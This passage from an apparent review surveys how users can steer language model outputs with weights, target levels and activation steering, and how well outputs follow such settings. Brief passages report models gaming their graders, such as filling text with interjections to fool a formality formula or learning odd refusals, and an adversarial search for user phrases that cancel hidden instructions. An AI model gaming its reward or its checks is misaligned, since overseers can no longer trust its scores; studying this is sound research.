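They also devised a simpler rule and chose it for their experiments. With N attributes, it sets the requested level of an attribute with weight w to the maximum if w is at least 1/N, and otherwise to a fraction N × w of the range. The table compares the levels requested for two attributes.

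| Weights | Weight as fraction | Quarter circle | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | 71%, 71% | 100%, 100% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 60%, 40% | 83%, 55% | 100%, 80% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 80%, 20% | 97%, 24% | 100%, 40% |

Under the simpler rule, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 only lowers the requested brevity, because the requested accuracy is already at its maximum.

None of the three conversions accounts for how much accuracy a shorter answer would lose on the given prompt. Suppose accuracy in the training data runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and brevity from 0.3 to 0.8. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the simplest conversion sets targets of 0.82 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. The compromise answer D is very close to these targets, at 0.78 and 0.5, but no weighted sum would select it. The same weights applied directly select B, although some users would be happier with D.

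The simpler rule sets targets of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.7 for brevity, and none of the heat pump answers reaches both. Such targets are common because the rule is designed to set them at or beyond the front, where training data is scarce. When Yang and colleagues scored a standard dataset, most answers clustered in the middle of the range and few were near the front.

They therefore had the model write more answers of the rare kind. They requested the maximum on every attribute except one, which they set to a random level, and scored the results. They discarded answers that fell below a threshold on all attributes, such as the 70th percentile, and trained the model on the rest, along with original answers that passed the same filter.

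Extra examples help when a combination is rare, but not when it is impossible. If a user wants every technical qualification in 50 words, no example can show the model how to do it. The model will still write something, which may miss the requested accuracy, the requested brevity or both. The weights could have determined which attribute to prioritize, but the model receives only the levels. In Peysakhovich and Berman's molecule experiments, asking directly for one unusual combination of properties gave a lower reward than not guiding the model at all.

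Users who can move every slider freely can easily choose a combination that is rare in the training data. SteerLM's seven attributes with ten levels each allow 10 million settings, and its roughly 400,000 training conversations can cover at most 4% of them. Coverage is even lower when attributes are correlated. Correctness and helpfulness almost always rise together in *HelpSteer2*, so a model trained on those ratings would get hardly any examples of answers rated 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness.

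Yang and colleagues report that their method gives a better range of trade-offs than *Rewarded soups*. They also report using about a tenth of the GPU hours that separate reinforcement learning runs would need, since the method requires only ordinary fine-tuning of a single model. Lee and colleagues later found *Rewarded soups* well ahead of this method on harmlessness and helpfulness.

### Adding a direction inside the model

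Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it or altering the prompt. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. Steering adds a fixed direction, v, multiplied by a strength, d:

h ← h + d·v

The later layers then continue from the altered numbers. The user can change d at any time, even halfway through a conversation.

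Finding v requires examples with and without the attribute. The simplest method averages h over each group and subtracts one average from the other. Another method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses h to tell the two groups apart, and takes its coefficients as v. Bo and colleagues used probes. For their slider from "budget" to "luxury", they had GPT-4o write answers that would suit people at each end, then trained a probe at each layer of the steered model.

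Either way, v captures whatever separates the two groups of examples. If the luxury answers are also longer, the slider may change length as well as price. A two-ended slider also suits some preferences poorly. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this for cuisine, which they had to reduce to a single scale.

The largest safe d depends on the model and on v. Castillo and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 144 examples per concept. In the table, "quality" combines fluency with how well the answer follows the user's instruction, and all scores are out of 2.

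| Strength | Concept, difference of averages | Quality | Concept, linear probe | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.30 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.46 |

The difference of averages has a narrow useful range. Below a strength of 0.8 the vector does little, and by 2 the quality has fallen by almost three quarters. Beyond that, the text breaks down and even the concept fades. On Pythia, quality collapsed much earlier, falling from 1.44 to 0.25 at a strength of only 0.4. So a developer who gives users a slider from −100 to +100 needs to find the working range for each model and map the ends of the slider to it.

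The collapse happens partly because the model's later layers were trained on the values of h that occur in ordinary text, and a large d·v produces values that did not occur in training. In the many models that rescale h to a standard length before each layer uses it, a large d·v also shrinks the original content of h. If h has a length of 10 and d·v is perpendicular to it with a length of 2, rescaling leaves the original content at 98% of its former size. If d·v has a length of 20, the original content, which includes the user's question, shrinks to 45%.

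Using several sliders at once makes the problem worse because their vectors add up. The vectors for warmth and enthusiasm probably point in similar directions. If so, turning up both pushes h further than turning up two unrelated attributes would, and moving either slider changes both attributes. Bo and colleagues mostly steered one preference at a time, partly to avoid such instability.

The linear probe barely changed Qwen's answers at any strength, which shows that a direction can separate examples well and still be poor at changing what the model writes. This may not apply to the probes that Bo and colleagues used. They steered broad preferences with a different procedure, and reported that their probes worked on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters.

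Instructing Qwen to express the concept worked better than either vector, with a concept score of 1.19 and a quality score of 1.70. Bo and colleagues argue that steering is still useful because many people struggle to describe what they want, a slider allows finer adjustments than words, and users don't have to repeat the setting. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so only the developers of a closed model can use the method on it.

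Building control in from the start doesn't guarantee a smooth slider either. When Castillo and colleagues steered Mancelle with signals computed from examples, the concept score stayed between 0.26 and 0.29 for strengths from 0 to 2, then rose to 0.37 at 3, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Quality fell only from 1.33 to 1.19 over the whole range. On a slider covering that range, the first third would have almost no effect on the concept score.

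### How the prompt changes the effect

The same strength can have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another, because steering starts from wherever the prompt has left h. As a simple illustration, suppose the chance that an assistant recommends an expensive restaurant is

1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

where s measures how far the prompt already leans towards luxury. For "somewhere cheap for lunch", let s be −2, which gives a 12% chance without steering. For "I want to treat myself", let s be 2, which gives 88%. Setting d to −2 lowers the first figure to 2% and the second to 50%. The slider has moved by the same amount, but the chance has fallen by 10 percentage points in one case and 38 in the other.

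Bo and colleagues see this interaction as useful. They imagine a woman on a low income who tells an assistant that she wants to treat herself and gets a suggestion far beyond her means. With a budget vector, the same request would move the suggestions towards the top of her own price range. A prompt can thus temporarily adjust the preference that a user has set with the slider.

The drawback is that a steering strength of 50 on the slider specifies how strongly to steer the model, but doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of the attribute in the answer. A target level specifies that amount, so a developer can measure whether the answer has it.

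### What products offer

In 2023 NVIDIA released a 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model that anyone could try online, and advertised user control over creativity, complexity and verbosity. The model had learned nine attributes, including toxicity. Dong and colleagues had warned that malicious users could request toxic or violent answers, and had suggested letting users control only some attributes unless they showed a legitimate need for the rest.

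Consumer assistants have since adopted simpler controls. In December 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose More, Less or Default for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Amazon followed in February 2026 with Alexa+ presets built on five dimensions. In July 2026, Google was reportedly testing voice controls for Gemini.

The ChatGPT options let users choose an amount, but only relative to the default. Someone who chooses "Less" for emoji can't say whether they want a few or none, or whether a single emoji would bother them. The same choice can also have a different effect when the default changes. If a new model is warmer by default, "More" may be too warm for someone who liked the old result.

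Presets limit users' choices further but are easier to test. Four options with three positions each allow 81 combinations, and five dimensions with three positions each would allow 243. A developer who offers only a handful of presets can check each one on many prompts and leave out combinations that the model handles badly. The drawback is that users may not find the combination they prefer.

Users also can't tell from a label like "More warm" how the setting works. A company could add a sentence to the hidden instructions, supply a target level to a model trained to follow it, or add a vector to the activations. A vector can damage the text when its strength is too high. Hidden instructions keep the text fluent, but the user's messages enter through the same input and may override them. Castillo and colleagues tested an extreme case by searching for phrases that would cancel a requested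 concept and adding them to the user's message. The phrases cut the effect of written instructions on Qwen to 26% of its original strength, compared with 73% for the SteerLM-style model and 92% for Mancelle, which has a separate input.

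## Whether the output follows the setting

A control has *fidelity* when the output follows the setting and nothing else changes. It obviously fails when a user's message cancels the setting. Four tests catch less obvious failures.

The most basic is *monotonicity*: raising the weight or level of an attribute should never reduce that attribute. A system that picks the highest weighted total from a fixed set of answers always passes. Suppose it picks an answer with accuracy a and brevity b when the weight on accuracy is w, and one with a′ and b′ at a higher weight, w′. Each answer has the higher total at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

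(w′ − w) × [(a′ − a) − (b′ − b)] ≥ 0

If accuracy fell, brevity would have to fall at least as far. The original answer would then be better on both attributes, so it would have scored higher at w′ too. When a trained model fails this test, the likely cause is therefore its training rather than the trade-off.

Trained models sometimes fail to follow the weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models trained to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. Syntax scored 0.926 when three qualities had equal weights, but only 0.662 when the researchers gave syntax 60% of the weight, because the model settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. The weights failed completely on a Llama model and worked partially on a Qwen model.

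Equal changes to the setting should also feel roughly equal to the reader. A developer could check this by showing people answers from neighbouring settings and asking which has more of the attribute. The Bradley–Terry formula puts the two answers 1.1 apart if 75% of people pick the one from the higher setting, but only 0.2 apart if 55% do. A weight can fail this test even when the output follows it perfectly. For the two heat pump answers, all of the change happens at a weight of 0.71. The change looks gradual when averaged over many prompts, because each prompt switches at a different weight, but a user reading one answer at a time sees an abrupt change.

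Changing one attribute's weight should not change attributes the user left alone. Someone who raises the weight on accuracy has agreed to lose some brevity, but not to a colder tone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures such side effects by fitting a line, for each prompt, to a judge's score for another behaviour as the steering strength varies. The slope is the change in that score per unit of steering. Because a change can only be seen on prompts where the behaviour could appear, the researchers used six sets of prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. For example, if a warmth slider made an assistant less willing to refuse dangerous requests, a test on recipes would miss it.

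Finally, the result should hold across prompts. A slider can increase humour on average while removing it from some answers, so a developer should also report how often the attribute moved the right way. Even a slider that passes these tests may not suit the user on every prompt. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models as judges, notes that one weight vector can't express every trade-off that depends on the query.

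### Good answers at the wrong settings

The two measures that papers on trade-off weights commonly use don't correspond to any of these tests. One is hypervolume, the area of score combinations that the available answers cover, which is 0.62 for answers A and B when measured from zero. Adding the compromise answer D, which scores 0.78 on accuracy and 0.5 on brevity, gives

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.636

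The first term is the area that B covers. The second is the extra strip that D covers, between accuracies of 0.7 and 0.78, and the third is the strip beyond it that only A covers.

D therefore raises hypervolume by less than 3%, but the percentage depends on the starting point for measuring the area. Starting from an accuracy of 0.6 and a brevity of 0.2, D raises the area from 0.08 to 0.096, a gain of 20%. Percentage gains in hypervolume from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same starting point and the same scores.

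*Expected weighted reward* is the average of the weighted totals at all the settings. Lee and colleagues describe it as the standard training objective for a model that takes weights as input. Unlike hypervolume, it depends on which answer each setting produces. Reversing the slider would leave the hypervolume at 0.62 but would lower the expected weighted reward over 11 evenly spaced settings from 0.785 to 0.63.

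Smaller faults barely affect either measure. Suppose a system swaps the answers at just two settings.

| Weight on accuracy | Correct system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | B | B |
| 0.7 | B | A |
| 0.8 | A | B |
| 0.9 and 1 | A | A |
| Hypervolume | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Expected weighted reward | 0.785 | 0.779 |

When a user of the faulty system raises the weight on accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8, accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Hypervolume doesn't change, and expected weighted reward falls by less than 1%. Both measures give a system credit for having good answers available, but neither shows whether a particular user got the one they asked for.

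Reporting the loss at every setting would only partly help. At 0.7, the faulty system's total is 0.01 below the best possible, even though its answer is more than twice as long as it should be. Near a setting where very different answers tie, their totals are almost the same, so a test of fidelity must also include the attribute scores.

Testing whether the output follows the setting also requires a standard for comparison. Tsoi and Dönmez use a model trained directly at the chosen weight to judge two substitutes that avoid this extra training. One is the model trained at the nearest available weight. The other is a blend of the models trained at the weights on either side. For a weight of 0.6 between models trained at 0.5 and 0.75, the blend would take 60% of the first and 40% of the second. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that this blend is not guaranteed to behave like a model trained at 0.6.

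### Wrong amounts and side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested fidelity more directly, using target levels. They asked language models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. They rescaled each attribute so that 0 and 1 were extreme values among 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, novel extracts and television synopses.

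Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and every request is a move from one point to another. *Steering error* is the distance between the requested point and the output's point. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. *Orthogonality*, their measure of side effects, is the part of the model's move at right angles to the request, divided by the length of the model's whole move.

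Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read and no more formal, but the model makes it 0.2 harder and 0.15 more formal. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.15²), or 0.18. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, because the change in difficulty was a third smaller than requested. The text moved √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25 in total, so orthogonality is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

The main test had 64 source texts with 32 requests each. Each request specified changes to three of the four attributes, in words such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". Because these words are vague, Chang and colleagues sorted the changes into the same bands before measuring the error. They also chose requests evenly across the space, so that unusual ones such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

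The tests covered 16 models, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini and members of the Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at getting the amount right, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, so the typical rewrite moved about as far off course as in the requested direction.

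Orthogonality also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for equal increases of 0.3 in length and formality and gets 0.3 and 0.1, orthogonality is 0.45, even though no other attribute changed. Because every request involves changes to three attributes, much of the 0.718 could come from errors of this kind.

Requests that involved reading difficulty but left formality alone give clearer evidence of true side effects. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. This tendency also made the model less accurate when a request combined opposite changes, such as "harder to read and less formal". Its median error was 0.535 for these requests, compared with 0.404 for requests to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction.

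Better prompts mainly helped the model change the requested attribute by the right amount. The best wording cut miscalibration for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts, including one that told the model to change nothing else, also reduced side effects slightly, but the side effects remained severe. Picking the best of four rewrites from the same model helped more, giving an error of 0.404, lower than any single attempt by a larger model. Each further doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the error by at most 0.031.

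Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as the penalty. To keep the experiment simple, they measured only reading difficulty and formality and asked for a change in one at a time, so orthogonality here measures true side effects. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
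|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 rewrites, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The miscalibration of 0.986 before training is about what a model would score by returning every text unchanged. The model did this on 13% of requests, which kept side effects low. Training ended the copying and brought the size of the changes much closer to what was requested, but side effects rose slightly. The version trained on orthogonality alone, without being trained to make the requested changes, avoided nearly all side effects.

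Training also nearly closed the gap in side effects between the two kinds of two-attribute request, mostly because side effects got worse on the easier kind. Orthogonality, the measure of side effects (higher is worse), rose from 0.216 to 0.322 when the attributes had to move together, and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 when they had to move in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues present the narrower gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes separately, but the individual figures are less encouraging.

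Activation steering also has side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of them for two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally caused more damage, although some weak interventions improved a few of the measures. No steering method offered a better trade-off than plain prompting at every level of effect.

### Numbers and levels written in the prompt

A user could write the weights into a prompt, such as "80% accurate, 20% brief". Lee and colleagues' model could follow such percentages after being trained to do so, but a model without that training covered a much narrower range when given the same instructions. Chang and colleagues tried prompts with a scale from 1 to 10, and the improvement was minor. Luo and colleagues argue that a model given several preferences may not work out their relative importance, and may favour some while neglecting others.

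Numbers applied outside the prompt are more reliable, though still coarse. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a weight vector to divide activation steering among several values, such as social justice. Overall, the emphasis in the answers followed the requested weights. The paper does not claim that readers could tell apart single answers written at nearby weights, so this evidence does not support a slider marked in steps of 1%. Written instructions raised the emphasis on unrequested values somewhat more than steering did.

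Precise control seems to be difficult in general. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, a test in which control weakened as requests became more specific. SteerEval covers one concept at a time in a single exchange, so it doesn't show what happens when a user sets several sliders and continues the conversation.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Chang and colleagues' test on newer models. In the nearest equivalent, *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) studied a slider with five levels of complexity. They gave each model a scientific question and an expert's answer, and asked for five versions at once, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

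They expected three measures to rise at each level. *Jargon* was the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. *Information* was the number of separate facts, which GPT-4.1 counted. *Length* was the number of characters. For 98 questions, the table shows how often each measure rose at all four steps.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
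| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models nearly always made the answer longer but often didn't make it more technical. In some cases the extra text explained a difficult term from the level below, so the supposedly harder version was easier to read.

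Getting all four steps right is a strict standard, because a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, passes on only 41% of questions. The slider became unreliable at the top levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased jargon on every question between levels 1 and 2, but on only 55% between levels 4 and 5. For GPT-5.1, the figure fell from 95% to 28%, so its top level usually had less jargon than the one below.

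The labels may partly explain the poor results, since it isn't obvious that a senior researcher needs more jargon than a postdoctoral one. Panigrahi and August repeated the test with levels running from a child to an expert. The share of questions on which jargon rose at every step went up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, but only to 18% for GPT-5.1. On information, GPT-5.1 reached 51%, which is well above chance, because five versions in random order would be correctly sorted only once in 120 tries on average. Panigrahi and August are too harsh in calling that result close to chance.

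### When the grader isn't the reader

In most of these results, a formula, a reward model or another language model judged the output. If the same judge also supplied the training signal, a high score may show only that the model learned to produce what the judge scores highly, as with the refusals about yogurt that Lee and colleagues found. In principle, a slider could pass all four tests according to its own reward model even if the only change readers noticed was more exclamation marks.

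Chang and colleagues used formulas to avoid the errors of a learned judge, but a model can exploit a formula too. Their formality score counts parts of speech, with nouns raising it and adverbs and interjections lowering it. After training, the model made one news story less formal by filling it with adverbs and interjections, for example changing "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". As a side effect, the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though it's doubtful that many readers would find the slangy version nearly three grades harder.

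They also asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare original texts with their rewrites. Its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on both formality and reading difficulty, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. Guessing would match about 50% of the time, so the formulas and this judge were measuring noticeably different things on every attribute except length.

Luo and colleagues graded MATO's trade-offs between humour and helpfulness with two reward models that MATO doesn't train on, which makes the result more credible. But earlier papers relied on the same two models, so any quirk in them would affect all of the papers.

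Language models used as judges may also rate the same difference in quality as larger or smaller than people do. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared how widely judges and people spread their assessments of quality. The spreads matched closely for coherence and verbosity in *HelpSteer2*, but many judges were less sensitive than people on other text benchmarks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and language models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10.

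Direct evidence from readers is scarce. The human annotators in the SteerLM study ranked answers by overall quality and did not check whether they matched a requested level. Panigrahi and August gathered more direct evidence by having 16 people, mostly from research backgrounds, explore unfamiliar scientific topics with a five-level complexity slider. Ten said the levels needed to be more distinct, and six of those said some neighbouring levels felt much the same. One gave levels 1 and 2, and levels 4 and 5, as examples.

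GPT-5 mini, which wrote the answers in that study, was also the model that never raised all three measures together in the later test. The participants had independently said that these measures should change. All 16 mentioned jargon, 13 mentioned information and 12 mentioned length. Their complaints therefore fit the automatic results, at least for this model. But they knew which level they had chosen, and nobody asked them to sort unlabelled answers. Panigrahi and August add that even if a model moved every measure the right way, we still don't know how large a step must be before a reader notices it.

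## Whether stated weights beat weights inferred from behaviour

A slider that works perfectly still depends on the user choosing the right number. Someone might set accuracy to 0.8 but keep preferring the answers that a weight of 0.6 would select. A system could instead estimate the weights from what the person chooses, rates or asks for.

Developers can infer a person's weights from their choices between pairs of answers by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to that person instead of a crowd. The difference between the two answers' weighted totals, multiplied by a constant k, replaces the difference between their rewards. A higher k means the person picks the answer with the higher total more reliably. The software searches for the weights that make the person's choices most likely.

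Suppose the true weight on accuracy is 0.6 and k is 10. For the heat pump answers, B's total is 0.08 higher, so the person picks B 69% of the time. Someone with a weight of 0.8 would still pick B 35% of the time, so one choice is weak evidence of a person's weight. If every comparison were as informative as this one, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13 after six choices and 0.04 after 50. The best answer switches from B to A at a weight of 0.71, so six choices are too few to tell which answer this person should get, while 50 are usually enough. This is the easiest case because only one weight is unknown.

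### Arguments for asking and for inferring

Asking users for their weights works from the first message, when the system has no history to learn from. But the system could instead start with average weights, which may suit a user better than slider settings they have misjudged, or ask them to compare a few sample answers.

A stated weight is also easy to inspect and correct. Developers can give inferred preferences some of this advantage by displaying them. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a recommender system that infers a written profile of each user's taste from their behaviour and shows it to them. Displaying a setting helps less if people don't know what it means. One participant in the study by Bo and colleagues pointed out that the chatbot and the user may understand a slider position differently.

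Behaviour also mixes preferences with habits and biases. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite research showing that people prefer answers that agree with them and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Weights inferred from such choices would reward agreement and assertiveness, which few people would ask for. But people may state weights that reflect how they would like to be. If someone sets brevity to zero because they think serious readers want detail, and then skims every answer, their behaviour may be the better guide to what they want.

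The main argument for inferring weights from behaviour is that people misreport what influences them. To test this, psychologists have someone judge many cases whose characteristics vary, use regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the judgements, and compare those weights with the ones the person reports. Chen and colleagues summarise this research, including work by Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), Reilly and Doherty (1992) and a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), as showing that people have real but partial insight into their own judgements. Johansson and colleagues (2005) reported that people can even explain choices they never made.

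A mismatch between reported and estimated weights clearly favours inferring weights over asking for them only if it comes from a lack of insight, and it can have other causes. If someone judges inconsistently, the regression may estimate their weights badly even when they report them well. The researcher may also have measured the wrong thing, for example by counting the numbers in a text to measure how informative it is, when the person calls a text "informative" if it taught them something.

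Choices can also reveal features that nobody thought to put on a slider. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared written criteria with models trained directly on people's judgements, such as which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers voted for. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. These figures describe tastes that groups share. The study doesn't separate purely personal preferences from noise, so it doesn't show how much of one person's taste a slider would miss. People also can't easily check or correct a feature they can't name.

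### What 1,396 people said and what they rewarded

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. (It is unrelated to Liang and colleagues' training method of the same name.) Each participant first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of seven attributes. The attributes were creativity, fluency, factuality, safety, helpfulness, covering several viewpoints and reflecting the user's values. Participants then held a median of six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

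People set many of the sliders near the top. The average ratings were 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency, and 33 people gave all seven attributes the same rating. Chen and colleagues therefore looked mainly at relative priorities, measuring how far each rating was above or below that person's average.

They then needed to measure the attributes in each answer. They wrote a text formula for each one, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality and the number of cautionary phrases for safety. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, lists and headings, and refusals. In simplified form, their model of a rating was

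rating = conversation effect + sum of [(β + γ × priority) × feature] + model and position effects + error

For each feature, β is the number of rating points an average person adds when the feature increases by one standard deviation. γ is how much that number rises when the person's stated priority for the feature is one standard deviation higher. If sliders predicted what people reward, γ would be positive.

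Across the seven attributes, the average γ was 0.09 (p = 0.30), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average person rated answers 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length, although no slider mentioned length. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered them by 2.14. The answers were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words and a cap that cut some off mid-sentence, so the length result doesn't show that people would want longer answers from a modern assistant.

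The formulas were poor measures of what people perceived. After each conversation, participants rated how well their preferred answer performed on each attribute. How factual they found the answer was related to its length but had almost no relationship with its density of numbers and names. The sliders could therefore have failed because of the formulas, not because participants lacked self-knowledge.

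Chen and colleagues checked this with a measure based on perception, the average of other participants' ratings of each model's performance on each attribute. People who gave an attribute a higher priority did give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The average γ rose to 0.93, or 0.85 when they estimated the effects of this measure, the formulas and a third measure together. When they deliberately mismatched the attributes, for example by comparing a person's priority on safety with each model's reputation for creativity, the average γ fell to −0.06.

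That result needs caution because models seen as good at one attribute were usually seen as good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.92 between attributes. After the researchers removed this general impression of quality, γ was still positive, but only 0.29. The comparison was also not part of their original plan. Still, the result suggests that people can state priorities among qualities they perceive, and that a simple text formula is a bad way to act on those priorities. Reward models trained on people's ratings of correctness or coherence might do better, but Chen and colleagues did not test any.

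### What people asked for in their own words

After each conversation, participants could also comment freely. Chen and colleagues used rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers, then checked whether those requests matched each person's ratings in other conversations.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in a larger share of their conversations, relative to the share in which they asked for longer ones, rewarded length less. Going from no requests about length to asking for shorter answers in half of conversations would lower the reward for length by an estimated 6.16 points, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56. Few people came close to that extreme, and a typical difference between participants, one standard deviation, lowered the reward by 0.78 points. The relationship also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Relative priorities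 among the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much a person rewarded length.

An independent coder's reading of a sample suggested that the rules found about a fifth of the requests and that roughly a quarter of their flags were false positives. Better detection might strengthen the relationship, although Chen and colleagues point out that such errors can distort an estimate in either direction.

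This is a reason for a product to offer a length slider alongside one for something as broad as helpfulness. The support is only indirect, because the participants were reacting to answers they had seen, and setting a length slider before seeing any may be harder.

### Why PRISM is close to a draw

Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a person helped predict which of two answers that person would rate higher. They started with a pooled model, which uses the same weights for everybody and got 65.8% of pairs right, and then added different kinds of information.

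| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, applied to models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Ratings by people with similar stated priorities | −0.11 |
| Reasons the person gave in other conversations | −0.17 |
| Personal weights inferred from other ratings | −0.02 |
| Personal taste for particular models | +0.13 |
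| Comments about length and format in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Demographics and experience | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

Neither stated priorities nor inferred weights improved on the pooled model. Of the personal information tested, only the comments produced a gain whose 95% interval was entirely above zero (0.02 to 0.24 percentage points), and even that could be luck. If the study's 12 comparisons were independent and none of the information helped, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one such interval. The estimated gain is one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs.

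People do seem to differ, so inference probably failed because there was too little data. After the researchers adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average reward for length was 0.23 and its standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these rewards follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal. But estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 across features. Even in simulations with real, stable differences of the size the researchers had found, the correlation for length was only 0.044.

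If three conversations produce a correlation of 0.044, a standard formula for the reliability of longer tests implies that a system would need roughly 65 to reach 0.5. Many regular users of an assistant will have that many conversations, though they rarely rate four answers in each. PRISM therefore can't show whether inferred weights would beat stated ones given a long history. In PRISM-X, a follow-up two years later, fine-tuning on an individual's preference data brought only marginal gains over using pooled preferences.

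Asking people for their weights failed for a different reason. They used the sliders to rate each attribute's importance in general, without seeing how much the available answers differed on it. People asked this way adjust too little for an attribute's range. There was also no slider for length, the feature with the largest effect. A tie between vague sliders and ratings from six conversations doesn't mean that better versions of the two methods would tie.

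People gave fairly consistent reasons for their choices across conversations, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves of their history. But the reasons did not help predict their ratings elsewhere. Consistent answers about preferences are therefore weak evidence that the answers predict behaviour.

People's weights also change with the request, which is a problem for both methods. For example, longer answers earned an extra 1.68 points per standard deviation in conversations about controversial topics. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, so even a perfect estimate of someone's average weights would often be wrong for the question they had just asked.

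The pooled model's accuracy also depends heavily on differences between the 21 models. In later turns, where people chose between two answers from the same model, the feature weights predicted the preferred answer only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant that uses weights to pick among its own answers has to make this harder kind of comparison.

PRISM also favours inferred weights, because it scores predictions by whether they match ratings. If a person tends to rate agreeable answers highly and sets a slider to counteract that, this test would count the setting as an error, even though it may serve them well.

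Stated preferences also did poorly in LiteraryTaste, a 2025 dataset by Chung and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, it links 60 readers' descriptions of their taste to their choices between 100 pairs of creative texts each, and the descriptions were of limited use in modelling the choices. Creative writing is a hard test for stated preferences, since it is one of the fields where Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria missed most. People may be better at stating how long an explanation of a heat pump should be.

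### A slider, a calibration and a chatbot that learns

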